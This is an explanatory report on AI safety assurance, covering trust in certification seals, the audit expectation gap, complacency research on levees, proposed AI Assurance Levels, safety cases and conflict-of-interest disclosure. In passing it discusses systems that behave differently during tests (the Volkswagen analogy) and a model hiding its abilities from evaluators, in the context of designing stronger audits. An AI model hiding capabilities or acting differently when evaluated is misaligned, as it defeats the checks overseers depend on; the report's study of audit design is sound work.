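Research on older seals is another reason not to assume that certification labels easily win people's trust. In the early 2000s, many online shops displayed seals from outside organizations that vouched for their privacy practices or reliability. In *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals* (2004), McKnight, Kacmar and Choudhury tested whether such seals helped people trust an unfamiliar web business and found them ineffective.

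A seal can fail because shoppers are sceptical of it, but also because they don't notice it or have never heard of the issuer. Some of the Swiss interviewees were sceptical. One called the label's criteria "beautiful words, but all blah blah blah", and admitted that she often didn't read such messages.

The economist Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) that websites with a well-known privacy seal from the certifier TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. He argued that TRUSTe checked too little, so its seal appealed most to sites that needed help to look respectable. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly recertification more than 1,000 times, and the company settled.

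Edelman also looked at BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, and found that it did tend to identify better sites. Shoppers needed a way to tell the two seals apart, because believing both meant overtrusting TRUSTe and ignoring both meant missing useful information from BBBOnline.

### Can people tell a strong audit from a weak one?

The AI label experiments provide little evidence on whether people's trust depends on how rigorous the audit behind a label was. Every participant in the Swiss survey saw the same label, so the results can't show whether a label from a much weaker audit would have raised trust just as much. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people most wanted seals based on verification of the AI system but understood those seals least. A company could therefore satisfy that demand with a seal that suggests the system was verified, even if very little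 verification was done.

*Beyond Black Boxes* found that labels displaying principles of trustworthy AI made people rate systems as more trustworthy than simple labels did. This is a concern because a careless certifier can print "fairness" on a label as easily as a careful one, so the word doesn't show how thoroughly anyone checked for unfairness.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could tell one group that an outside evaluator spent four days on an early version of a model and found no serious flaw, and tell a second group that the evaluator spent 30 days on the released version, with full access, and also found none. If both groups reported the same trust, their trust would have poor resolution in Lee and See's sense. Showing both descriptions to a third group would also be useful, because people who overlook the difference between four days and 30 when they read only one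 description may notice it easily when they compare the two.

A fourth group, told only that the model was "independently tested", might be the most informative. If its members trusted the model about as much as those who heard about the 30-day audit, they would be assuming that an unspecified test was a good one. Developers could then gain by leaving out the details of weak audits. If the fourth group's trust was closer to the four-day group's, evaluators who do thorough work would have a reason to describe it.

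### The expectation gap

Accountants have argued for decades about a similar misunderstanding. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or frauds large enough to affect a reader's decisions. Under international auditing standards, the auditor provides "reasonable assurance", which is high but not a guarantee. Auditors examine samples, and a manager who forges invoices and persuades a supplier to confirm them can deceive a competent auditor. Many people nonetheless take a clean audit to mean that there is no fraud, or even that the company won't go bankrupt. Accountants call this difference between what the public expects and what auditors deliver the "expectation gap".

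Unreasonable public expectations explain only part of the gap between what people expect of auditors and what auditors deliver. In *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993), the accounting scholar Brenda Porter divided the gap into three parts. People expect some things that no auditor could provide at a sensible cost. They expect others that auditors could reasonably provide but that professional standards don't require. And auditors sometimes fail to do what the standards do require.

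All three could arise with AI. A reader who thinks a passed test rules out every misuse of a model expects too much, but she can reasonably assume that the testers examined the version she can use. Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly examine the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and better public education would not fix that. An evaluator who promises to check every transcript and then skips half of them is at fault.

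The phrase "independently tested" is especially easy to misunderstand because it means only that somebody outside the company ran some tests, not that the model passed them. People probably assume it means more because they are used to other tested products. An electric heater that fails its safety test is not supposed to reach the shops, so a tested heater on the shelf has presumably passed. An AI evaluator, however, usually cannot stop a release. "Independently tested" would accurately describe Astra, despite the simulated attacks that the institute reported.

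Pollsters and politicians sometimes encourage the comparison with other products. One question in the AIPI survey mentioned a safety review for advanced AI "similar to how new drugs are reviewed", and 68% preferred a formal review to relying mostly on companies' own tests. AIPI was asking about a proposal, and drug approval may be a good model for it. But in the United States, a drug company must show evidence from clinical trials, and the regulator can block the drug's sale. A voter with this in mind may hear that a model was "tested" and assume it has already been through a similar process, when an evaluator may have had four days and no say in the release.

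The gap may be easier to prevent in AI than it was in accounting. More than half of Verasight's survey respondents had no opinion on whom to trust about a model's safety, which suggests that many haven't yet decided what to expect from an AI audit. How evaluators and journalists use the word "tested" over the next few years could still influence what the public takes it to mean.

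## Whether trust in safety institutions produces complacency

A buyer who takes "independently tested" to mean "safe" is mistaken, but the mistake does harm only if it changes what she does, for example if she stops running her own tests or gives the system access to more of her records. Most research on whether trust makes people careless concerns floods, storms and epidemics, where people depend on public bodies for protection but can also protect themselves.

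### From trust to harm

Suppose a family lives behind a levee, an embankment that keeps a river from flooding the land around it. Their trust in the levee can hurt them only if three things happen. First, it has to make them think a flood is less likely or less serious than they otherwise would. Second, that belief has to make them less careful, so that they don't buy a barrier for the front door. Third, going without the barrier has to add more flood damage than the levee prevents. People can easily mistake evidence for one of these steps for evidence for all three.

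Some studies test whether protection lowers perceived risk. *Protection Motivation Status and Factors Influencing Risk Reduction Measures* reports a survey of flood-prone households in Bangladesh. About half of the respondents in a settlement behind an embankment did not expect severe flooding, and they gave the embankment as the reason. The other half had seen the embankment breached in recent years and were still afraid. Most people in the two other settlements expected severe flooding.

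In the same survey, respondents who expected a severe flood were more willing to raise the foundations of their houses, toilets and wells. *Adoption of Individual Flood Damage Mitigation Measures in New York City*, a survey of more than 1,000 homeowners, found more flood-proofing in high-risk zones, but it also mattered whether people thought the measures would work and felt able to carry them out. Frightened people often do nothing, which researchers call the risk perception paradox. *Unpacking Protection Motivation Theory* gives one explanation. It found that making households more aware of flood risk tended to produce excuses for inaction, such as the belief that public dams or the neighbours would take care of it.

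The harm from dropping precautions is less in doubt. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* cites evidence that homeowners' own measures are cost-effective and can substantially limit flood damage.

Trust can lower people's perception of risk without making them less careful. *How trust shapes individual resilience to natural hazards* (Nicholas, Donovan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which students who trusted the source of hazard information thought they were at less risk but were more likely to follow evacuation orders. A researcher who measured only perceived risk might have called these students complacent.

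### What 100 studies of natural hazards found

Nicholas and colleagues reviewed 100 studies published between 2000 and August 2025, covering 32 countries and territories. They extracted 209 relationships between trust and resilience, which roughly means how well people prepare for, respond to and recover from a hazard.

| Relationships | More trust, more resilience | More trust, less resilience | Mixed or no effect |
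|---|---|---|---|
| All 209 | 58% | 33% | 10% |
| Trust in government and authorities | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Flooding, whoever or whatever people trusted | 46% | 42% | 12% |

The 33% is not an estimate of how often trust causes complacency, because only 30% of the relationships concerned preparedness and 19% perceived risk. The rest covered such things as evacuation, insurance and recovery. The review also treats lower perceived risk as lower resilience, so a woman who worries less because she has a good levee would count as less resilient, although she may be right to worry less. Nicholas and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that most of the studies did not assess how much protection the levees and other works gave.

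The percentages also count small and large effects equally, and one study can contribute several relationships. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether trust changed behaviour or the reverse. Someone may come to trust a levee because their house has stayed dry behind it.

Studies of trust in government have conflicting results, even within one country. In Yushu, China, people who thought the government competent were more likely to prepare for disasters, apparently because they did what it recommended. In Wenchuan, also in China, people with more trust in government prepared less, as did people in a study in Jordan. People with more trust felt less vulnerable to floods in France but perceived a higher flood risk in Chile, where trust had no effect on perceived risk from earthquakes and tsunamis.

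Nicholas and colleagues found no clear trend for trust in protective works, such as levees and shelters. The individual studies suggest this is because people rely on the protection they trust, which can mean either leaving home or staying. During a cyclone in India, people who had confidence in the shelters went to them. During wildfires in Portugal, people who had confidence in their pumps and sprinklers stayed at home to fight the fire.

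Some of the findings do look like complacency. Swedish homeowners who doubted public flood protection were more likely to take measures of their own, and rural North Americans who thought highly of their local fire department did less to protect their homes against fire. But if the fire department is good, these homeowners may have sensibly left part of the work to it. Nicholas and colleagues think that many negative results reflect a shift of effort from households to institutions, which need not leave a community less safe overall.

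### The levee effect

A levee stops ordinary floods, so more people build behind it. When a flood overwhelms the levee, more people and property are in its path, and the residents may be less prepared. This is called the levee effect. In 1964, engineers built levees around the village of Char Jabbar in Bangladesh, and many people moved in. In November 1970, a cyclone sent water over the levees, and about 6,000 people died.

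The best measurements are of building on floodplains. *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding, Lin and colleagues) used data on thousands of levee systems across the United States and about 70 years of annual land-use maps to compare urban growth before and after levees were built. Urban growth accelerated by 62% on the protected floodplains after construction, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. The county figures help account for growth that would have happened anyway, but officials may have built levees where they expected towns to expand.

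Ding and colleagues interpret the result as a clear change in how people perceived the risk, but they measured buildings and did not ask anyone about risk. People who knew exactly how much safer the land had become might also have built more on it. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, an account of the project, the team accepts that a better definition of the levee effect would include the resulting risk as well as urban growth.

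The levee effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, which Ding and colleagues attribute to laws restricting floodplain development. Similarly, Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports that American developers have built 844,000 homes on floodplains since about 2000, fewer than they would have built had they chosen available land at random. If the laws did cause the reversal, governments can limit the levee effect without persuading people to feel less safe.

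*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) examined flood deaths along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where a levee has protected the right bank but not the left since the 1960s. In the record flood of 2017, three people per 100,000 died in a protected rural area and one per 100,000 in an unprotected one. In a pair of towns, the rate was two per 100,000 in the one with the stronger levee and one per 100,000 in the other. Similar shares of the protected and unprotected land had flooded.

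This is what one would expect if levees made people complacent, but the evidence is thin. Given the populations that Ferdous and colleagues list, the rates imply about three deaths with a levee and one or two without in the countryside, and about three with and one without in the towns. A single overturned boat could have produced the difference. Nobody measured how well residents had prepared, and the towns differed in other ways, including literacy. Ferdous and colleagues urge caution. They also note that the protected areas suffer less damage from ordinary floods and have had more economic growth, so even a real difference in deaths in one extreme flood would not show that the levee had done more harm than good.

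### When trusted people give warnings

Trust can also make people more careful. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of disaster knowledge, official trust, and sources of warning information*, surveyed 517 residents of Hainan, a Chinese island that typhoons often hit, soon after a very destructive one. Those with more trust in officials, experts and weather services thought typhoons were more dangerous. The participants were a convenience sample, and most had university degrees, but the result makes sense because officials in Hainan warn people about typhoons, and people who trust them believe the warnings.

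The pandemic produced similar evidence about behaviour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Trust as a catalyst*, surveyed 1,395 Chinese students in late 2022 and found that those with more trust in the government said they complied more with health rules, such as wearing masks and washing their hands. The paper claims to refute any negative relationship between trust and compliance. That claim is too strong for a survey of students who reported their own behaviour, especially as some rules, such as staying in during lockdown, left them little choice.

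A later study involving two of the same researchers, *Risk-driven or authority-based* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), found a more complicated result. It surveyed 2,305 people in China, nearly all of them under 30, and compared respect for authority and fear of infection as reasons for following health rules. Trust strengthened compliance among people who respected authority, but weakened the link between fear of infection and compliance. For example, someone who wears a mask because she is afraid may take it off if she trusts the government to control the outbreak.

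Much of the conflict in this research may therefore come from differences in what trusted parties tell people. Trust gives people a reason to leave when officials warn of a storm, but a reason to stay when engineers say a levee will hold. Most AI safety assurance resembles the engineers' message, because its usual conclusion is that a system is safe enough. But evaluators also issue warnings, as Britain's AI Security Institute did about Claude Mythos, and people who have learned to distrust all evaluators will ignore those too.

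### Critical trust

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003), in *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, found that trust has at least two dimensions. They asked people about the government's regulation of five risks and used principal-component analysis, a statistical method, to find which answers tended to vary together. One group of answers concerned general trust, including whether the government was competent, caring, fair and open. The other concerned scepticism about how it made risk policies and carried them out. People may therefore be able to avoid complacency by being sceptical of these policies, without having less general trust in the government.

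The two dimensions were independent, so a person can score high on both. She may think a regulator is competent and well-meaning, and follow its advice, but suspect that industry had too much influence on its latest rule. Pidgeon and his colleagues called this combination critical trust. *Scepticism, reliance and risk managing institutions* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and Walls, 2007) later modelled it as reliance together with scepticism. Poortinga and Pidgeon argue that a society may often work better with critical but involved citizens than with fully trusting ones.

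People need some knowledge of an institution to question it well. For *Critical trust*, Walls, Pidgeon and colleagues (2004) held 30 focus groups about British safety regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive, and found that people's ideas about them were often ambiguous and contradictory. EHS Today's *Britain's Occupational Safety Agency Trusted as Risk Regulator* (2003) reports that the public trusted the Executive highly because it seemed independent of vested interests, but had little understanding of its core functions. Someone with so little understanding can be sceptical in general but would struggle to say what the regulator should have checked.

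Reducing trust in safety institutions does not guarantee better scrutiny. SciPod's *Understanding Trust, Mistrust, and Distrust in the Nuclear Sector* describes research by Markku Lehtonen and colleagues on groups of independent experts who challenge the nuclear industry and its regulators. France and Sweden have given such groups stable funding and a formal role in policy. In Finland they have remained weak, partly because Finns trust the state and the nuclear safety authority and have seen no serious incidents for years. They are also underdeveloped in Spain, where people deeply mistrust state institutions and politicians use the issue of nuclear power to attack each other.

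Scepticism is useful only if people rely less on poor sources than on good ones. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested this with 152 students, who estimated the annual risk of death from activities such as rock climbing. Each student had two advisers, one with errors of typically about 5% and the other about 20%. The students learned the right answer after each of the first 16 estimates, then made 16 more without feedback.

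The students relied only slightly more on the better adviser. They scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 means equal reliance on both advisers and 1 means complete reliance on the better one. A statistician who knew the size of the errors would have given the better adviser about 94% of the weight. The students' stated trust differed even less between the better and worse advisers than their behaviour did, and they put more trust in advisers who shared their values, although shared values had nothing to do with accuracy. People who rely on AI audits seldom get feedback like this, so they will probably find it harder to tell good auditors from bad ones.

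### When complacency cancels the benefit of an audit

Suppose a hospital tests every AI system before buying it and catches 70% of those with a serious flaw. Out of 100 flawed systems, it misses 30. Then an outside auditor that catches 60% of flawed systems starts checking every system first. The auditor misses 40, and if the hospital tests as carefully as before, it catches 28 of those and misses 12.

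But the hospital may decide that it no longer needs to test so much. If its own checks now catch only 20% of flawed systems, it finds 8 of the 40 that the auditor missed. The other 32 get through, compared with 30 before the audit existed, so patients are slightly less safe. The break-even point is 25%, at which the hospital catches 10 of the 40 and misses 30.

Complacency can cancel the whole benefit of an audit, but in this example it has to be severe. If the hospital's detection rate falls from 70% to 50% because it trusts the audit, it misses 20 flawed systems. That is more than the 12 it would miss if it stayed vigilant, but still far fewer than the 30 it would miss without an audit. The result also depends heavily on how good the audit is.

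| Flawed systems missed, out of 100 | Audit catches 30% | Audit catches 60% | Audit catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's checks still catch 70% | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| Hospital's checks fall to 50% | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| Hospital's checks fall to 20% | 56 | 32 | 16 |
| Break-even point for the hospital's checks | 57% | 25% | None |

In general, if the audit catches a share a of flawed systems and the hospital originally caught a share b, the hospital's break-even catch rate is (b − a)/(1 − a). If the audit is at least as good as the hospital's original checks, the hospital could stop testing and miss no more flaws than before. If the audit catches only 30%, more flaws get through than before once the hospital's catch rate falls from 70% to below 57%. Complacency is therefore most dangerous when people relax because they believe a weak audit is strong.

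That belief could make the hospital's decision to cut its testing look sensible. If its managers think the auditor catches 95% of flawed systems, they expect only five of the 100 to get past it. Even if the hospital's own checks now catch only 20% of those, the managers expect it to miss four, compared with 30 before the audit, while saving most of the cost of testing. In fact it misses 32, because the auditor catches fewer flawed systems than they believed.

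These figures assume that the hospital's misses are independent of the auditor's. If their misses have a correlation of 0.25, the break-even point rises from 25% to 40%, so a smaller amount of complacency does harm.

An audit can also help some buyers and hurt others. A small clinic that never tested anything has no checks to cut, so it gets the full benefit, while a hospital that used to test well may cut its testing and end up worse off. Levees can have similarly uneven effects even when nobody becomes complacent. According to UC Davis, researchers found that the Sny levee system on the upper Mississippi prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year. But for up to a third of the homes behind it, the risk of damage was higher than it would have been without the levees, because a levee failure is so catastrophic.

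### Long success and shared responsibility

Psychologists have studied complacency more directly in people who supervise machines. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while supervising an automated system that monitored the engines. They missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability had stayed constant than when it had varied. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they caught most failures.

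Competing tasks and apparent reliability, the two conditions that made people miss failures, could both occur with AI audits. A procurement officer who has read 40 clean reports and has ten other contracts to negotiate is unlikely to read the 41st closely. The audits may also seem more reliable than they are because, until something goes wrong, an auditor that missed a flaw looks just as successful as one that had no flaw to find. Finland's experience with nuclear power suggests that a long period without incidents can weaken scrutiny across a whole country.

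Adding another person doesn't necessarily reduce complacency. In a 2001 study of flight crews, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that a second crew member did not prevent errors caused by relying too much on automation. Each person may assume that the other is checking. In AI assurance, a developer's engineers might expect the auditor to find what they missed, while the auditor relies on the developer's monitoring and the customer relies on both of them.

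The comparison with automation is imperfect. A pilot has seconds to notice a fault and can usually see the instruments, whereas a customer may have weeks to examine an audit but no access to the model. Pilots miss faults mostly through inattention, but a customer may have deliberately chosen to spend less on testing, and training in vigilance would do little to change that choice.

### Who has precautions to relax in AI?

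Members of the public have few precautions to give up, because refusing to use a model does not protect them from other people's misuse of it. Their most important precaution is probably political, and they may stop asking their representatives for stronger laws if they hear that independent auditors are now inside AI companies. There is not much sign of this yet, since many Americans say that AI companies have done too little to prevent harm.

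Customers have far more precautions they could relax. A hospital can test a system on its own cases, restrict which records it can open, have staff review its decisions and keep the old procedure ready in case the system fails. A regulator can retest models, read incident reports and employ engineers who understand both. The history of aircraft certification shows the danger of an agency delegating so much that it stops understanding the product. Developers' employees may have the most important precautions, such as isolating dangerous tests, reading the monitoring logs and telling a manager when something looks wrong.

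Either Anthropic or the outside evaluator could presumably have checked the internet connection in the misconfigured test environment behind Anthropic's July 2026 incidents. Nobody has shown that either one checked less because it was relying on the other, so it is unclear whether shared responsibility made them careless.

The flood research applies only partly to these groups. Families behind a levee risk their own homes, but a company that buys an AI system may put other people at risk, so its managers' sense of safety may matter less than legal and budget requirements. They might cut testing because they think a certificate will protect them in court, even if they doubt that the system is safe. The result would be as harmful as complacency, but a survey of their trust would not detect it.

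The growth in building, which the levee research measured best, may be its most relevant finding. After a good audit, a hospital might use an AI system in ten departments instead of two, without cutting any of its checks. In the earlier example, the audit reduced the number of missed flaws from 30 to 12 as long as the hospital tested as before. If the harm from a missed flaw grows in proportion to use, the audit's benefit disappears once the hospital uses the systems two and a half times as much. Wider use also brings more benefits, so it may still be worthwhile, but the hospital should decide knowing how much the audit could have missed. One remedy, suggested by American floodplain laws, is to limit the uses that an audit can justify.

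None of the studies above measured how customers' precautions change when an AI system passes an audit. Complacency among customers, regulators and developers' staff is plausible, but its size is unknown. Researchers could measure it by recording how many hours customers spend testing a system, and how much access they give it, before and after its developer announces an audit. They would also need to test whether customers relax their precautions as much after a four-day audit as after a rigorous one.

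## Stating how much assurance an audit gives

Customers can respond differently to a four-day audit and a rigorous one only if they know which one they are reading about. Auditors could state an audit's strength and limits in the conclusion itself, not just in an appendix, because people who repeat a conclusion usually leave out the appendix.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that every audit of a frontier developer state one of four AI Assurance Levels. The level describes how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

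| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion | Feasible when (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of a model, used from outside with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Already |
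| 2, moderate | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, safety cases, incident records and staff | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own tests gave the results it reported, and it followed its release procedure | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Any system, decision or member of staff, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027 |
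| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, the hardware itself and surprise inspections | That nobody has a method of cheating the inspectors have never thought of | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it tried to evade them | Possibly late 2027 |

For their level 3 and 4 dates, Brundage and colleagues assumed that significant investment would begin soon. They also guessed, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million a year.

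Suppose a company secretly trains a dangerous model. A level 1 auditor tests only the model the company gave her, so she cannot discover the secret one. A level 2 auditor also reads samples of the company's logs, but would probably still miss it. At level 3, she adds up the computing power used by all declared projects and may notice that thousands of chips were used for something else. At level 4, she does not trust the company's computing records, so she checks the hardware, arrives at short notice and offers rewards to staff who report hidden work.

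An auditor at level 1 or 2 can catch carelessness but is much less likely to catch a lie. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call this the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests.

Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes these audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which would probably gain from wider auditing, and employees of leading AI companies.

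The evaluations of late 2026 do not fit the scale exactly. SecureBio's four days with Astra were shorter than even the few weeks typical of level 1. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for level 2 but cover only a few agreed claims. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has access that goes beyond level 2 in some respects, but it usually cannot see the models' architecture, which a level 3 auditor would see. Giving a level for each claim the auditor checked would be more informative than reporting only the lowest level that any part of the work reached, which would lead readers to undervalue access like METR's.

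The levels also describe which kinds of problem an audit can find, not how often it finds them. A level 2 audit should have a higher detection rate than a level 1 audit, but a careless level 2 auditor could easily do worse than a careful level 1 auditor.

### When a conclusion should expire

In the running example, a model that passes its audit has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Suppose the developer then updates the model every week, and each update has a 2% chance of introducing the flaw. If no update removes it, the chance of a flaw after 20 updates is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98²⁰, or about 40%, which is twice the chance before the audit. The certificate on the company's website would not show this increase.

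Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If the company materially changes any of these, the certificate would be invalid until an auditor had reviewed the change. They also want things that change faster to be checked more often. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review major events such as a release or an incident when they happen, and monitor the model's everyday behaviour automatically.

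It is difficult to decide which changes are material enough to void a certificate. If every update did, a model that changes weekly would hardly ever have a valid certificate, and buyers would learn to ignore that it lacked one. If only a new model did, a company could start letting the old model run code on customers' computers and still keep its certificate. Brundage and colleagues accept that there is no agreement yet on which changes should count.

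A sensible list would cover changes to the model (any further training), to its safeguards (removing or loosening a filter) and to its use (new tools, or a move into hospitals). A certificate can also become outdated even if the company changes nothing, for example when someone publishes a new kind of jailbreak. A fixed end date gives some protection against whatever the list leaves out.

Someone also has to notice the change. The company will usually know before anyone else, and it may prefer to think it was minor. At level 2, auditors would compare the statistical signature of the model they tested with that of the model the public is using, so they would not have to rely entirely on the company to report a substitution.

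### Recording doubts in a safety case

A safety case can record more doubt than a certificate can. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt it. Suppose a developer claims that its filters stop novices from obtaining instructions for making a nerve agent. It would be a rebutting defeater if a tester obtained the instructions last week, and an undercutting one if every tester wrote in English.

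If the safety case lists these objections and the developer's answer to each, a critic can see where the argument is weakest. The developer should also state the argument's assumptions. For example, the claim about filters assumes that nobody has stolen the model, since a thief could run it without the filters.

But people can write a safety case to justify what they already believe. On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers.

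The inquiry found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They came to treat the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", so the safety case recorded doubts, but the aircraft kept flying without anyone resolving them. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* recounts the inquiry's complaint that safety cases had created a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

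Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem lies in the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, a form of confirmation bias, and that a regulator who reads their argument may come to think the same way. In a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process avoids this bias because a company that must follow fixed steps does not choose what evidence to show the regulator.

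Peter Ladkin (2014), a computer scientist, replied by asking why the engineers who check aircraft designs on the American regulator's behalf did not suffer badly from confirmation bias. The two 737 MAX crashes a few years later weakened that reply, but they don't support Leveson's argument either, because Boeing was working under a detailed certification process.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases because those criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They also point out that researchers have done little to test whether safety cases work, which makes it hard to say whether the Nimrod case was typical.

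Bloomfield and Rushby say in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that good outside reviewers help against confirmation bias but usually review the work only occasionally, and mostly near the end. As a remedy, they want safety case writers to search for defeaters systematically throughout the work and document what they find. The writers can also produce a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that this will also prevent excessive caution, which can lead to good systems being rejected.

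These steps would have made it harder for the Nimrod team to leave its assumption unexamined. But a team convinced that its aircraft is safe can write a weak countercase and then refute it. It would be better for someone else to write it, and an outside auditor with good access could do so while the developer is still building the AI model.

### Why confidence is hard to express as a number

An AI safety case might depend on ten claims, each of which the auditor considers 95% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If they tend to fail together, perhaps because they all assume that the model was not hiding its abilities during tests, the chance could be as high as 95%. In the worst case, where no two can be false at once, it is 50%. The auditor usually doesn't know how the claims are related, so she can't choose between these figures.

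Another approach is to count objections. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes "Baconian probability", which reports how many defeaters (objections to the case) a team has resolved out of the number it found. Even with a score of 18 out of 20, the two remaining defeaters could be fatal. A careless team that found only two defeaters and resolved both would get a perfect score. The method also doesn't specify how much each answer should raise confidence.

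Bloomfield and Rushby do use numbers, which they call confirmation measures, to weigh individual pieces of evidence. One common measure compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. The auditor in the running example passes 90% of sound models and 40% of flawed ones, so a pass is 2.25 times as likely for a sound model. If nearly all models pass a test whether or not they have the flaw, a pass adds almost no support to a safety case, even if the case spends 50 pages on it.

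*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) argues that no single measurement is enough to assess an assurance argument as a whole. Its method also assesses how well the argument supports the claim, whether it answers the objections, and which doubts remain. Whoever approves the system must explicitly accept those doubts. For an AI model, a regulator would probably learn more from the list of accepted doubts than from a percentage.

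### "The model passed an independent safety audit"

Readers of this invented sentence cannot tell what the auditor looked for or whether the result is still valid. An auditor could replace it with the following statement.

> Four of us tested version 4.2 of the model from 1 to 26 March. The developer chose and paid us. We looked for one flaw, a way for a moderately skilled attacker to get past the safeguards against hacking. We could use the model as customers do and with its filters off, but we saw no training records. We made about 2,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, all in English, and none succeeded. We did not test conversations longer than an hour. The developer told us the public is using the same version, but we did not verify this. We estimate that our methods would find such a flaw about 60% of the time, but nobody has measured this. Our assurance is limited (level 1). Our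 conclusion lapses on 30 June, or earlier if the developer retrains the model, loosens a filter or lets the model run code on customers' systems.

A hospital that wants the model to run code in its records system can see from the statement that the audit does not cover this. A journalist can see that four weeks of testing in English is weaker evidence than "passed" suggests. The statement would also reduce the expectation gap, because it lists some of what the auditors did not do.

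The auditor should also write the short summary, because otherwise the developer's press office will write it. It might read: "In four weeks, outside testers found no way past the model's safeguards against hacking. They saw no training records, and the result expires on 30 June."

If a developer refuses to show its training records without a good reason, the audit statement should mention the refusal and count it against the developer. If the auditor writes only "we saw no training records", readers could mistake the refusal for an ordinary limit of the audit. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors have standards for such cases.

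### When a warning makes advice worse

The statement includes the fact that the developer chose and paid the auditors. This disclosure is meant to make readers trust the auditors a little less, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave people worse off.

Cain's dissertation describes two experiments. In one, 147 students guessed the value of jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jar closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers told only some estimators about this conflict.

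The other experiment had 261 participants and used the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers with a disclosed conflict had to write out the disclosure by hand.

| Average | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion, coins | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
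| Adviser's suggestion, houses | about $204,000 | $236,000 | $255,000 |
| Estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. Cain and his colleagues suggest that some advisers felt free to exaggerate because they had warned the estimator, while others were trying to offset the discount they expected. Estimators did discount the advice more after the warning, but not by enough. In the house experiment, disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by about $19,000 but widened the gap between those suggestions and the estimators' own estimates by only about $14,000.

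The loss to estimators was statistically significant for houses and just missed the usual threshold for coins (p = 0.052). People in the coin experiment also tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. The house experiment largely avoided this problem, and its result is more convincing.

Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, later repeated the house experiment with slight changes. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed the conflict. She found little or no support for separate effects on estimators, such as less accurate estimates. But in her data combined with the original study's, estimators still earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict.

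Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three other experiments in which disclosure helped. It reduced bias when advisers could gain or lose a reputation, when estimators could punish bad advice, and when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) likewise points out that the advisers in the 2005 study faced no such pressures.

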